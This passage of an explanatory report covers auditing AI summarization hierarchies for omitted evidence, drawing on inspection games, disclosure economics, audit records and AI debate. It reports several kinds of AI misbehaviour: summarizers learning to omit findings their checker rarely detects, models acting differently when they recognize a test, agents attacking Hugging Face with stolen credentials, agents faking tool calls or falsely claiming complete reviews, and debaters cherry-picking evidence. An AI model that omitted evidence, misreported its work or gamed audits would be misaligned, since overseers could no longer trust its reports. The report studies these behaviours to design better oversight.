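Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent threshold for a state that might break a disarmament treaty.

With G = 1 and F = 9, the chance of detection must exceed 10%. The single-prompt checker caught 36.9% of omissions in the test with clinical notes, so q must exceed 0.1/0.369, or 27%. In the running example that is about 2,700 leaves. If a program does the checking, a person has to reread only the flagged leaves, about 170 at the checker's false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

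| Loss if caught, as a multiple of the gain | Chance of detection needed | Share of leaves to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Impossible with this checker |
| 9 | 10% | 27% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.27% |

If the loss is less than about 1.7 times the gain, the summarizer benefits from omitting evidence even when the auditor checks every leaf, because this checker misses too many omissions.

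These shares don't depend on how rare omissions are, unlike the sample sizes needed to find an omission. A sample of 270 leaves has a 13% chance of containing any of the five lost findings, but it could deter deliberate omissions if the penalty for getting caught were 99 times the gain. It wouldn't stop a summarizer from dropping a finding because of a length limit.

False alarms weaken the deterrent, as Avenhaus also shows, because a summarizer that risks a penalty even for complete work has less to gain from being complete. If a false alarm costs as much as a caught omission and the false-alarm rate is α, omission stops paying only when

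q × [s × (G + F) − α × F] > G.

For the single-prompt checker, the required audit rate rises from 27% to 32%. The best yes/no judge in the same test caught more omissions (42.3%) but also flagged 32.1% of the clean notes. With that judge, the auditor would have to check 75% of the leaves. A person should therefore confirm an omission before anyone imposes a penalty for it.

### Why the draw must be random

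One of Avenhaus's examples is ticket inspection on public transport in Munich. If inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would pay and the inspectors would collect no fines. If nobody checked, many passengers would ride free. Neither is stable, so the inspectors have to check at random. In his model, the best rate is the fare divided by the fine, so with a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, they should check one passenger in 20.

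In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that fare inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests one reason was that regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before a check. A summarizer that can predict which leaves the auditor will read has the same advantage. An average audit rate of 27% is no deterrent if the chance of an audit is nearly 100% for some leaves and zero for the rest.

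*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) extends the problem to many targets. A hospital audits its employees' access to patient records, and an employee who knows the audit probabilities chooses the record with the highest expected payoff. In the hospital's best plan, the records it audits generally all offer the employee the same expected payoff, and it doesn't audit records that nobody would want to misuse.

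For a leaf audit, this means checking a leaf more often if hiding its content is worth more. If suppressing a safety complaint gains 4 instead of 1, and F is still 9, the chance of detection must exceed 4/13, or 31%. With a sensitivity of 36.9%, the auditor would have to check 83% of such leaves. The hospital can safely give some records no chance of being checked only because, in the model, the hospital knows exactly what each record is worth to an employee, whereas a leaf auditor doesn't know what hiding each leaf is worth.

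Blocki and colleagues also assume that a harsh penalty harms the hospital even if nobody is caught, because fear makes it a worse place to work. A harsh penalty for omissions could similarly make summaries worse, because a summarizer might respond by including every oddity in every document, which would leave less room for other content under a fixed length limit.

### What changes when the auditor announces the policy

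An auditor can announce the odds of an audit without revealing which leaves it will cover. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows why this can help. In its model, an inspector has fewer inspections than time periods, and the other party can see when each inspection takes place.

Suppose a contractor writes three monthly reports and wants to hide one finding, while the auditor can audit only one report. An audit always catches a hidden finding, and the contractor loses as much by being caught as it gains by hiding the finding successfully. By von Stengel's formulas, the auditor should audit the first report with probability 1/4. If the audit is still unused, the auditor should audit the second report with probability 1/3, and the third with certainty.

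If the auditor doesn't announce its audit odds in advance, the contractor also acts at random and sometimes hides the finding while an audit is still possible. If the auditor publicly commits to the same odds, the contractor complies until the audit is used. At those odds, complying and hiding are equally good for the contractor, and a slightly higher audit rate would make complying strictly better.

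But there is a one in two chance that the auditor uses the audit in the first or second month, and the contractor can then hide the finding without risk. On average, the contractor gets half the value of a hidden finding. The auditor can reduce this to a third by waiting for all three reports and then picking one at random, because the contractor never sees that the audit is over.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study applicants who might misstate their circumstances to get a benefit. They treat ties more pessimistically, assuming that indifferent applicants do whatever is worst for the auditor. Under this assumption, there is sometimes no optimal policy, but the auditor can get as close as desired to the best possible result. In practice, the auditor should set the audit rate slightly above the threshold.

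Das and colleagues also find that adjusting the audit rates after seeing the applicants' reports gives no advantage over fixing them in advance. This result assumes that no single applicant can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports, so it may not hold when one model writes all 10,521 summaries.

### What a penalty means for a model

A fine cannot change how a language model behaves if nobody retrains it. The company that supplies the model bears the loss, and it might lose a contract and test its next model more carefully.

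If developers train a model on audit results, G and F become differences in reward. A summary that omits evidence might gain G because graders prefer short texts with a clear conclusion, and lose F when an audit finds the omission. Training makes the kind of summary that scores higher on average more likely, and the inequality predicts which kind that is, whether or not the model calculates anything.

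Retraining on caught omissions may therefore teach a summarizer to include the kinds of findings whose omission the checker detects, rather than all decisive findings. Suppose half of the decisive findings are failed tests, whose omission the checker detects 70% of the time. The other half are doubts about a method, whose omission it detects only 3.8% of the time. Its average sensitivity is still 36.9%. If the auditor checks 30% of the leaves, the audit catches a missing failed test 21% of the time and a missing doubt 1.1% of the time. With a threshold of 10%, training would favor summaries that report failed tests and leave out doubts.

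The audit results would then look better because nearly all the remaining omissions would be of the kind the checker rarely notices. Its sensitivity would fall from 36.9% to about 3.8%, even though the checker itself had not changed. If it found no omissions in a sample of 300 leaves, an auditor who still assumed 36.9% would conclude that at most 2.7% of all leaves have an omission, when the correct limit would be about 26%. The auditor should therefore measure sensitivity again after each round of training, for example with planted findings that the developers have never used.

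A model could also learn to tell audited documents from others by features such as format or subject. Researchers have found that some language models behave differently when they appear to recognize a test, so an audit should look as much like ordinary work as possible.

### What silence reveals

Economists have asked when a reader should treat silence as bad news. In 1981 Paul Milgrom analyzed a seller who can prove the quality of a product or say nothing, but cannot lie. Suppose a generator manufacturer has a cold-start score from 0 to 100, and buyers know that it ran the test. A manufacturer with a score of 100 will publish it. Buyers then expect silent manufacturers to score below 100, so one with 99 does better to publish too, and so on down the scale, until buyers assume that any manufacturer that stays silent has the lowest score.

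The argument depends on buyers knowing that the evidence exists. In 1985 Ronald Dye considered managers who may have no information to disclose. If only half of the manufacturers ran the test and buyers can't tell which, a silent manufacturer may have no score to report. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, a manufacturer with a score below about 41 does better by keeping quiet. If 90% of manufacturers ran the test, that cutoff falls to about 24.

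The reader of a final report is in a much worse position than those buyers. Only one leaf in 500 is decisive in the running example, so a report that omits a decisive finding looks normal. A hospital network can change this by requiring every test site to report a cold-start result. It would then know that each site has a result and could treat a missing one as a warning.

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein study a speaker who knows two facts that bear on a request and a listener who can verify only one of them. For instance, each fact might be a score equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, with the request justified if the two scores add up to at least 1. A listener who checks one score at random and accepts if it is at least 1/2 makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If the speaker chooses which score to show and the listener requires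 at least 2/3, the error rate drops to a sixth.

Letting the speaker choose which score to show works here because the listener knows that there are exactly two scores and that the hidden one is no better. Citations in a final report also let the summarizer choose what the reader checks. But the reader doesn't know what other evidence the summarizer had, so they can infer little from the citations about what is missing.

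A leaf author, such as a supplier, can also disclose a failed test in the expectation that the summary will omit it, and benefit from the omission. A leaf audit can catch this because it starts from the original document. Penalizing the summarizer would not penalize the supplier, which might change its behavior only if it bears the loss F itself. A leaf audit cannot find a test that the supplier never put into any document.

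### Air monitors and village roads

Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitoring sites measure particulate pollution only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around these sites. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when its recent air quality had been good.

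Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so strategic behavior is the likely explanation. Zou also found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap vanished when a site's monitor was retired. Local governments may have contributed, since cities were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day. Cities use these warnings to ask people to pollute less.

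The average gap of 1.6% is small, but the larger gap near the legal limit is a concern for leaf audits. If summarizers respond to a predictable audit in the same way, they will be least complete where a finding would change the decision, and the audit won't show this. The ground monitors could not have revealed the gap either, because they took no readings on the other days.

In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether shutdowns of pollution monitors coincided with local pollution alerts. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on alert days. They also tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar behavior in 14 metropolitan areas. An auditor can run the same kind of check on the list of leaves by comparing the dates of missing documents with the dates of known problems.

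In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran a randomized experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia to test what happens when an audit becomes certain. He measured missing spending as the gap between a project's official cost and an estimate by independent engineers. Raising the government's audit rate from 4% to 100% of projects reduced missing spending by eight percentage points.

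Olken also tried to get more villagers to monitor the projects, which had little effect on average. According to Olken's working paper, the effort reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three quarters of the spending. Similarly, a summarizer trained with a checker that notices failed tests but overlooks doubts could learn to report failed tests while still omitting doubts.

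An auditor who can check every leaf can imitate the Indonesian audits. With a smaller budget, the auditor has to avoid a predictable schedule like that of the air monitors.

### Submitting first, drawing later

Saving every layer before the draw matters more when the operator of the summarizer has something to hide, because the operator might control both the saved copy and the random numbers. The auditor can prevent this with a few steps:

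1. The operator submits the list of leaves and every summary in every layer.
2. A program computes a *hash* of these files, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, and the auditor deposits it with an outsider.
3. The auditor takes random numbers from a source that nobody could have known at the time of submission, such as the next day's public lottery, and uses them to draw the leaves by a rule fixed beforehand.
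4. The auditor reveals which leaves are in the sample only after checking the files against the hash.

This prevents the operator from repairing the selected branches and the auditor from picking convenient ones. If the organization produces monthly reports, the auditor should repeat these steps for each one so that nobody can infer how much of the audit budget is left.

Every leaf also needs a nonzero chance of selection, both to deter omission and to keep the estimates valid. Suppose the auditor draws 150 leaves from a high-risk stratum of 500 and another 100 at random from the whole collection. A high-risk leaf then has about a 31% chance of selection, which is above the required 27%. Any other leaf has a 1% chance. The random sample can reveal a large failure outside the stratum, but to deter omission there, the penalty for getting caught would have to be about 270 times the gain. Keeping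 the strata secret would help only until the operator worked them out from earlier audits. Blocki and colleagues likewise argue that an audit should still work when everyone knows its method.

Rotating checkers can close the gap in detection between missing failed tests and missing doubts. Suppose a second checker has the opposite strengths, catching 3.8% of missing failed tests and 70% of missing doubts. If the auditor picks one of the two checkers at random for each leaf, the average sensitivity is 36.9% for either kind of omission. At an audit rate of 30%, the chance of detection is 11% for both, just above the threshold. The summarizer no longer has a safe kind of omission, even though neither checker has improved. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) covers a similar case, in which each auditor can check only some targets, such as financial violations or privacy violations.

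Rotating checkers achieves nothing if they all overlook the same things, and even models from different companies may do so. The auditor should therefore test candidate checkers on known omissions and choose ones that miss different items. At least one checker should be a person.

### AI readers in the METR and Redwood investigation

Investigators don't always have a suitable checker available. In late July and August 2026, two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t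 fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts to about 10,000 novels. At eight hours per novel, one person would need about 80,000 hours to read them, or more than 40 working years.

The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large nested trees of sub-agents. These agents looked for patterns and selected a small number of excerpts for people to inspect. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, using about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided for free. This process was itself a summarization hierarchy, with the transcripts as leaves and the published account at the top.

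It also used a reader that closely resembled its subject. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not query.

Wijk and colleagues give three reasons to treat the agents' analysis with caution:

- The agents made errors and poor judgments that the investigators did not catch for some time, and others probably remain.
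- GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its choice of excerpts and its summaries may therefore have made the agents' conduct look better than it was, or their coordination more impressive.
- The agents might have been deceptive. The investigators noticed no case of lying in the analysis but were not confident that they would have detected it.

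Albergotti describes a case in which a second reader made the problem worse. One analysis agent did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. Another then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board," a reference to the message board the attacking agents used to coordinate.

Wijk and colleagues spot-checked the analysis and got somewhat better results by changing their prompts. They believe a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

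For one question, they started from a separate record, the agents' message board. They drew 100 messages from it at random and tried to find the action behind each one in the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. This tested whether the collection was missing agents, but not whether the AI readers had left out something important from the transcripts.

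To test that, an auditor would have to read some of the transcripts without AI assistance. Reading a single million-token transcript would take about 50 hours, so the auditor would have to sample passages. Reading 300 random passages of 2,000 words each would take about 40 hours. If the AI readers had missed nothing important in any of them, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share of passages with important omissions at about 1%. But someone would have to supply the context for many of these passages, since the investigators found excerpts hard to interpret without the surrounding text.

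## Records and challengers that make omissions visible

When a summarizer drops a finding, it normally keeps no record of having done so, and an auditor has to open leaves without knowing where to look. The organization that runs the hierarchy can require a *disposition record*, in which the summarizer at every node states whether it carried each input up, merged it into a named statement, or dropped it for a stated reason. If a summarizer then drops an input without reporting it, the record will have either a missing entry, which a program can find by counting, or a false entry, which a forward check can refute.

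### One node with 20 inputs

In the generator example, report 6,214 described three of eight generators that failed to start at −15 °C. Suppose the step-2 node above it receives the summaries of reports 6,201 to 6,220, and that on a new run the summarizer leaves report 6,214 out altogether. It files this record:

| Reports | Disposition | Statement or reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6,203 | Carried up | "One site found a coolant leak." |
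| 6,217 | Carried up | "One site measured fuel use 9% above specification." |
| 6,201–6,202, 6,204–6,208, 6,210–6,213, 6,215–6,216, 6,218 | Merged | "At 14 sites, every generator started." |
| 6,209, 6,219 | Dropped | Test postponed, no results |
| 6,220 | Dropped | Scan unreadable |
| 6,214 | Dropped | Nothing material |

The 2 reports carried up, 14 merged and 4 dropped account for all 20. If the summarizer had skipped report 6,209, the total would be 19, and a program could identify the missing report without interpreting the text of any report. The auditor also learns from the entry for report 6,220 that someone has to find a readable copy.

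The entry for report 6,214 is false, but it counts towards the total like a true one. To check it, someone has to open the report itself and not only the summary that the node received. This takes about ten minutes and settles whether the entry is true. If step 1 had already lost the failed starts, "nothing material" would be a fair description of the step-2 input, and the false entry would be in the step-1 record.

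Counting documents also misses details lost when findings are merged. On the earlier run, the summarizer turned the same report into "One site reported failures." If that run had been recorded, the document counts would balance and the statement named in the record would exist and be true, but the number and the temperature would be missing. To catch this, the step-1 summarizer has to list each document's findings separately, so that later nodes must account for every finding instead of every document.

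### Turning an absence into a claim

"Nothing material" is a poor reason for dropping a report because it only states a judgment. If the rules require a fact about every dropped report, such as how many generators failed to start, the summarizer must either mention the three failures or write something plainly false. Checkers are much better at catching false statements than omissions, as the test with clinical notes showed.

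*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same imbalance with answer keys for 240 vocabulary tasks. The researchers either added two wrong answers to a key or removed two valid ones, then asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to repair it. The model caught 70.6% of the wrong answers but restored only 10.0% of the missing ones. The proposed explanation, as Fox and colleagues summarize it, is that a reviewer can question only candidates it can name. A disposition record supplies the names, but that may not be enough. After the researchers accounted for false alarms, the imbalance remained even when a much stronger reviewer saw the full pool of candidates. The reviewer probably also needs a specific claim to test for each candidate.

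### Control totals and numbered documents

Accountants have long used counts to detect missing records. An appendix to the USDOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Select Application Controls Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons's Sentry Database* (2003) reprints the US government's audit guidance for computer systems. Under this guidance, source documents carry serial numbers, and a program reports any missing number so that someone can find out whether the document was void or lost. Each batch has a record count and a *control total*, such as the sum of its invoice amounts. The program recalculates both after every processing step, and a batch that doesn't balance should not proceed until someone explains the difference. Accepted and rejected transactions together must match what went in.

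An old IBM manual for the 1130 computer describes a variant called the "hash" total, which is the sum of account numbers or codes. (It is much simpler than the cryptographic hash that protects files before a draw.) For example, the report numbers 6,201 to 6,220 add up to 124,210. If the summarizer skips 6,209 and lists 6,210 twice, the count is still 20, but the sum is 124,211. Two errors can cancel out in a sum, so a program should compare the full lists of numbers where it can.

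*CascadeLedger* (2026) gives some evidence for keeping individual log entries. It covers systems that send a request to a small model first and to a larger one if necessary. The researchers inserted errors into the systems' logs, including 1,212 in one test. A ledger of individual events revealed every kind of error they had specified, while totals alone revealed none. They chose those kinds themselves, so the result provides little evidence about errors nobody thought of.

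*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) reports an experiment whose log listed 720 calls to a language model but whose final dataset had 713 rows. The researchers traced the difference to seven calls that had failed with connection or timeout errors, three at the decision stage, three at the audit stage and one at the escalation stage. Without the log, a reader of the dataset would have had no sign that anything was missing.

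Some software for preparing AI training data enforces the rule automatically. *CuratorKIT* (2026) requires every record to leave the pipeline either as a usable sample or as a rejection with a structured reason, and it saves each run's rejections to a file. A summarization hierarchy could adopt this design almost unchanged, except that the reasons for dropping something would depend on a model's judgment.

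### Who writes the record

A summarizer's own account of what it read is unreliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models collections of files to review, each small enough to fit in the model's input, and asked them to report the scope of their review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening the file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

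When the researchers required six of the models to use subagents, more runs covered every file, but the reviews that still had gaps were no more likely to disclose them. Depending on the model, between 83% and 100% of those reviews failed to disclose their gaps. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates don't apply to every kind of work.

A program should therefore log which documents the summarizer opened, based on what the system delivered to it, and the summarizer must not be able to edit that log. Smyth and colleagues, citing METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, note that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

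The log must also distinguish a document without findings from one that nobody could read. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes diagnostic tools that a security sandbox was silently blocking. The tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as "normal/empty" for weeks.

Even an accurate log of what agents read rules out only the simplest failure, which is never opening a relevant file. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time if they hadn't. In runs where they opened every file, agents still missed 32.4% of the defects, in some cases because they had read only part of a file.

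### The PRISMA rule for excluded studies

Medical researchers who write systematic reviews, which combine the available studies on a question, are also expected to account for what they left out. Under PRISMA 2020, the main reporting checklist for such reviews, they should cite studies that might appear to qualify and explain why they excluded them. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* gives the example of a study with the right treatment and patients but an ineligible comparison group. It also recommends listing potentially relevant studies whose full text the reviewers couldn't get. Reviewers don't have to explain why they excluded thousands of obviously irrelevant papers, so the list stays short enough to read.

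Many reviewers don't comply. *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist* (Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues, 2024) found that only 7 of 67 reviews that claimed to follow PRISMA 2020 met this item. *Sodium–Glucose Transporter 2 Inhibitors in Heart Failure* found that 2 of 36 reviews met a similar item on another checklist, AMSTAR 2, and *Probiotics in Irritable Bowel Syndrome* found that none of 27 did.

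In *Compliance of systematic reviews and meta-analyses in ophthalmology with the PRISMA statement*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) report the opposite, with 196 of 207 reviews (95%) meeting the PRISMA item. Their sample came from leading eye journals, and they gave credit for equivalent wording or a reasonable excuse. Ivaldi and colleagues required every essential element and left out reviews by Cochrane, an organization with strict reporting standards. Nobody has scored the same reviews both ways, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

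Reviewers also seem readier to report how many papers they excluded than to name them. In *Overview of systematic reviews of probiotics*, 65% of the reviews had a flow chart of the selection process, but only 25% listed the excluded papers. In the selection by Lee and colleagues, 278 articles remained after they removed duplicates, irrelevant papers and three they couldn't retrieve. They then excluded 45 that weren't systematic reviews, 25 that weren't clinical and 1 that wasn't about eyes, which left 207. The numbers add up, but a reader can't dispute any of the 71 exclusions from these numbers alone.

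Ivaldi and colleagues suspect that journals' word limits contribute to poor reporting. A summarizer under a length limit would face the same pressure, so its record should go in a separate file that doesn't count towards the limit.

### When records outgrow their readers

Storage is not much of an obstacle to keeping such records. *Candidate-Fate Accounting for Transparent Sensor Diagnostic Pipeline Search* (2026) uses a ledger that records one of six final fates for every candidate an automated search considers, including those it never tested. The main file took up 33 to 38 kilobytes per run.

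Reading the records is harder. The four steps of the running example have 20,520 inputs, so a record with 20 words per input would contain about 410,000 words and take about 27 hours to read. If step 1 listed 38 findings per document, about as many as in the clinical notes, that step's record alone would take about 500 hours to read.

If the records are summarized too, a line such as "1,900 reports dropped as routine" hides the entry for report 6,214 as effectively as the original summary hid the report. Programs can safely count, sort and search the entries, but the entries must remain available in full, and an auditor can compare a random sample of them with the leaves.

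The PRISMA approach of listing only near misses would shorten the record, but it relies on the summarizer to recognize them. If the summarizer classifies a report of three failed cold starts as immaterial, it won't list the report as a near miss. A fixed rule, such as requiring a separate entry for every report of a failed test, depends less on the summarizer's judgment.

### One leaf is enough

A record is most useful if someone has a reason to dispute it. That could be a *challenger*, a second reader who earns a reward for producing a leaf whose content changes the report's conclusion. The task suits a challenger because a decisive omission is easier to prove than to rule out. A single leaf can prove it, and anyone who doubts the claim can read that leaf. Showing that the report omits nothing decisive requires reading all 10,000 leaves. Even that might not be enough, since two findings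 may be decisive only when combined, and 10,000 leaves form about 50 million pairs.

A challenge could work like this:

1. The challenger receives the final report, the disposition records and every leaf.
2. The challenger submits a leaf, quotes the relevant passage and states how it changes the conclusion.
3. The summarizer, or the person responsible for it, can reply with another leaf.
4. A judge reads the submitted leaves and decides whether the conclusion changes.

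The reply matters because a single source document can also mislead. A challenger who submits report 6,214 has a strong case until the other side produces a letter from the manufacturer confirming that it has replaced the faulty heater in every unit. The challenger might then point to a test in which a repaired generator also failed. The judge reads only these three documents, not the whole archive.

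### The debate proposal

This exchange closely resembles a proposal in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) to train two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge who couldn't answer it alone. In the paper's only experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one for the correct digit and one for a wrong digit, took turns revealing them. The paper also showed that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited time settle a much wider class of questions than a single piece of evidence could prove. Both debaters in the experiment saw the whole image, though, and a challenger would likewise have to see every leaf.

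Later experiments used arguments in ordinary language. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AI systems, and people with mainstream and skeptical views improved by about the same amount. Final judgments correlated more strongly with the facts after debate (0.41) than after *consultancy* (0.20), in which a single AI system argues for one answer. The opponent may have brought up what the first speaker left out, but the comparison doesn't separate that from other benefits of hearing two sides.

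Debate's advantage over consultancy may shrink as judges improve. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used programming problems, debate beat consultancy by 0.140 with a 35-billion-parameter judge but by only 0.033 with a 122-billion-parameter one. With a simpler prompt, the larger judge's gain fell to 0.019, which could be chance. A stronger judge can probably work out more of a programming problem unaided, but it can't work out the content of a leaf it has never seen, so a challenger should remain useful however good the judge becomes. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) supports this. Judges without access to the source missed errors that depended on it, and using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not make up for the missing source.

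### Persuasive but selective challengers

A challenger can be selective too. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a debater can win the disputed claim honestly while choosing evidence that pushes the judge towards a different, hidden conclusion. A competitor of the generator's manufacturer might submit only failures, all of them genuine, and leave the hospital network with a false impression of how common failures are. An upheld challenge should therefore lead to a search for related leaves on both sides, and the final report shouldn't simply adopt the challenger's account.

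The challenger's style of argument may also sway the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) fixed in advance which facts each debater could use and varied how the debater connected them to the conclusion. The researchers concluded that cognitive biases compromise debate as a safety method. So the judge should read the leaf before the challenger's argument about it.

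Having the evidence in view doesn't guarantee a sound verdict either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked model judges to list the evidence for and against a claim before deciding. The judges sometimes gave a one-sided verdict even when their own list included opposing evidence.

Requiring a quotation shows the human judge where to look, but it does not reliably prevent verdicts based on irrelevant evidence. In one test in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the researchers withheld the relevant evidence for 300 claims and supplied only passages written for other claims. A small judge model still gave a verdict on 43 of them. Adding a larger auditor model that had to quote its evidence reduced this to 25, all based on passages about something else. A judge the same size as the auditor gave even fewer verdicts without an auditor.

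### Paying challengers to search

In the running example, a challenger who reads leaves at random would need to read about 1,670, on average, to find the first of the five omissions. That would take 278 hours and cost about $8,350 at $30 an hour, so a smaller reward wouldn't cover the search. Disposition records can make the search cheaper. If the summarizers dropped a fifth of all reports, as in the node above, and all five omissions were among those 2,000, a challenger who searched only the dropped reports would find the first omission after about 330 leaves, at a cost of roughly $1,700. That search would miss evidence lost in merges.

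A challenger paid only for finding omissions earns nothing when the report is complete, and may stop looking once they trust the summarizer. If they then raise no objections, that is only weak evidence that the report is complete. A basic fee would help, and so would planted findings, which also show how often the challenger notices a real problem.

Rewards can also lead to too many trivial challenges. At 15 minutes each, 200 challenges would take the judge 50 hours. Model reviewers are prone to raising too many. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a model about ten times larger found more of the missing answers, but only by proposing large numbers of unsupported additions.

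One remedy is a deposit that the challenger loses if the judge rejects the challenge. With a reward R and a deposit d, a challenge with probability p of success is worth making only if

p × R > (1 − p) × d, or p > d / (R + d).

With a reward of $1,700 and a deposit of $190, challengers break even on average if they have about a 10% chance of winning. Raising the deposit to $1,700 would lift that threshold to 50% and save the judge time, but it would also discourage a challenger who had found a serious omission but was unsure whether the judge would agree.

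A limit on the number of challenges avoids that problem, but challengers would have a strong incentive to fill unused places with trivia unless each challenge also carried a penalty. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) analyzes a related setting, in which two opposed parties each hold evidence and lose the share of attention assigned to any item they withhold.

None of this helps if the challenger tends to miss the same things as the summarizer and also finds nothing material in report 6,214. At least one challenger should therefore be a person, preferably someone who knows the subject or stands to lose if the final report is wrong.

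The people who wrote the leaves can also check for omissions. The record names the statement each report went into, so the organization can send that statement to the report's author and ask whether it leaves out anything important. Some authors will exaggerate the importance of their own findings, and others will have left or have something to hide, but each needs to read only one entry. The engineer at the mountain data center, for example, would only have to compare one sentence with a test they ran themselves.
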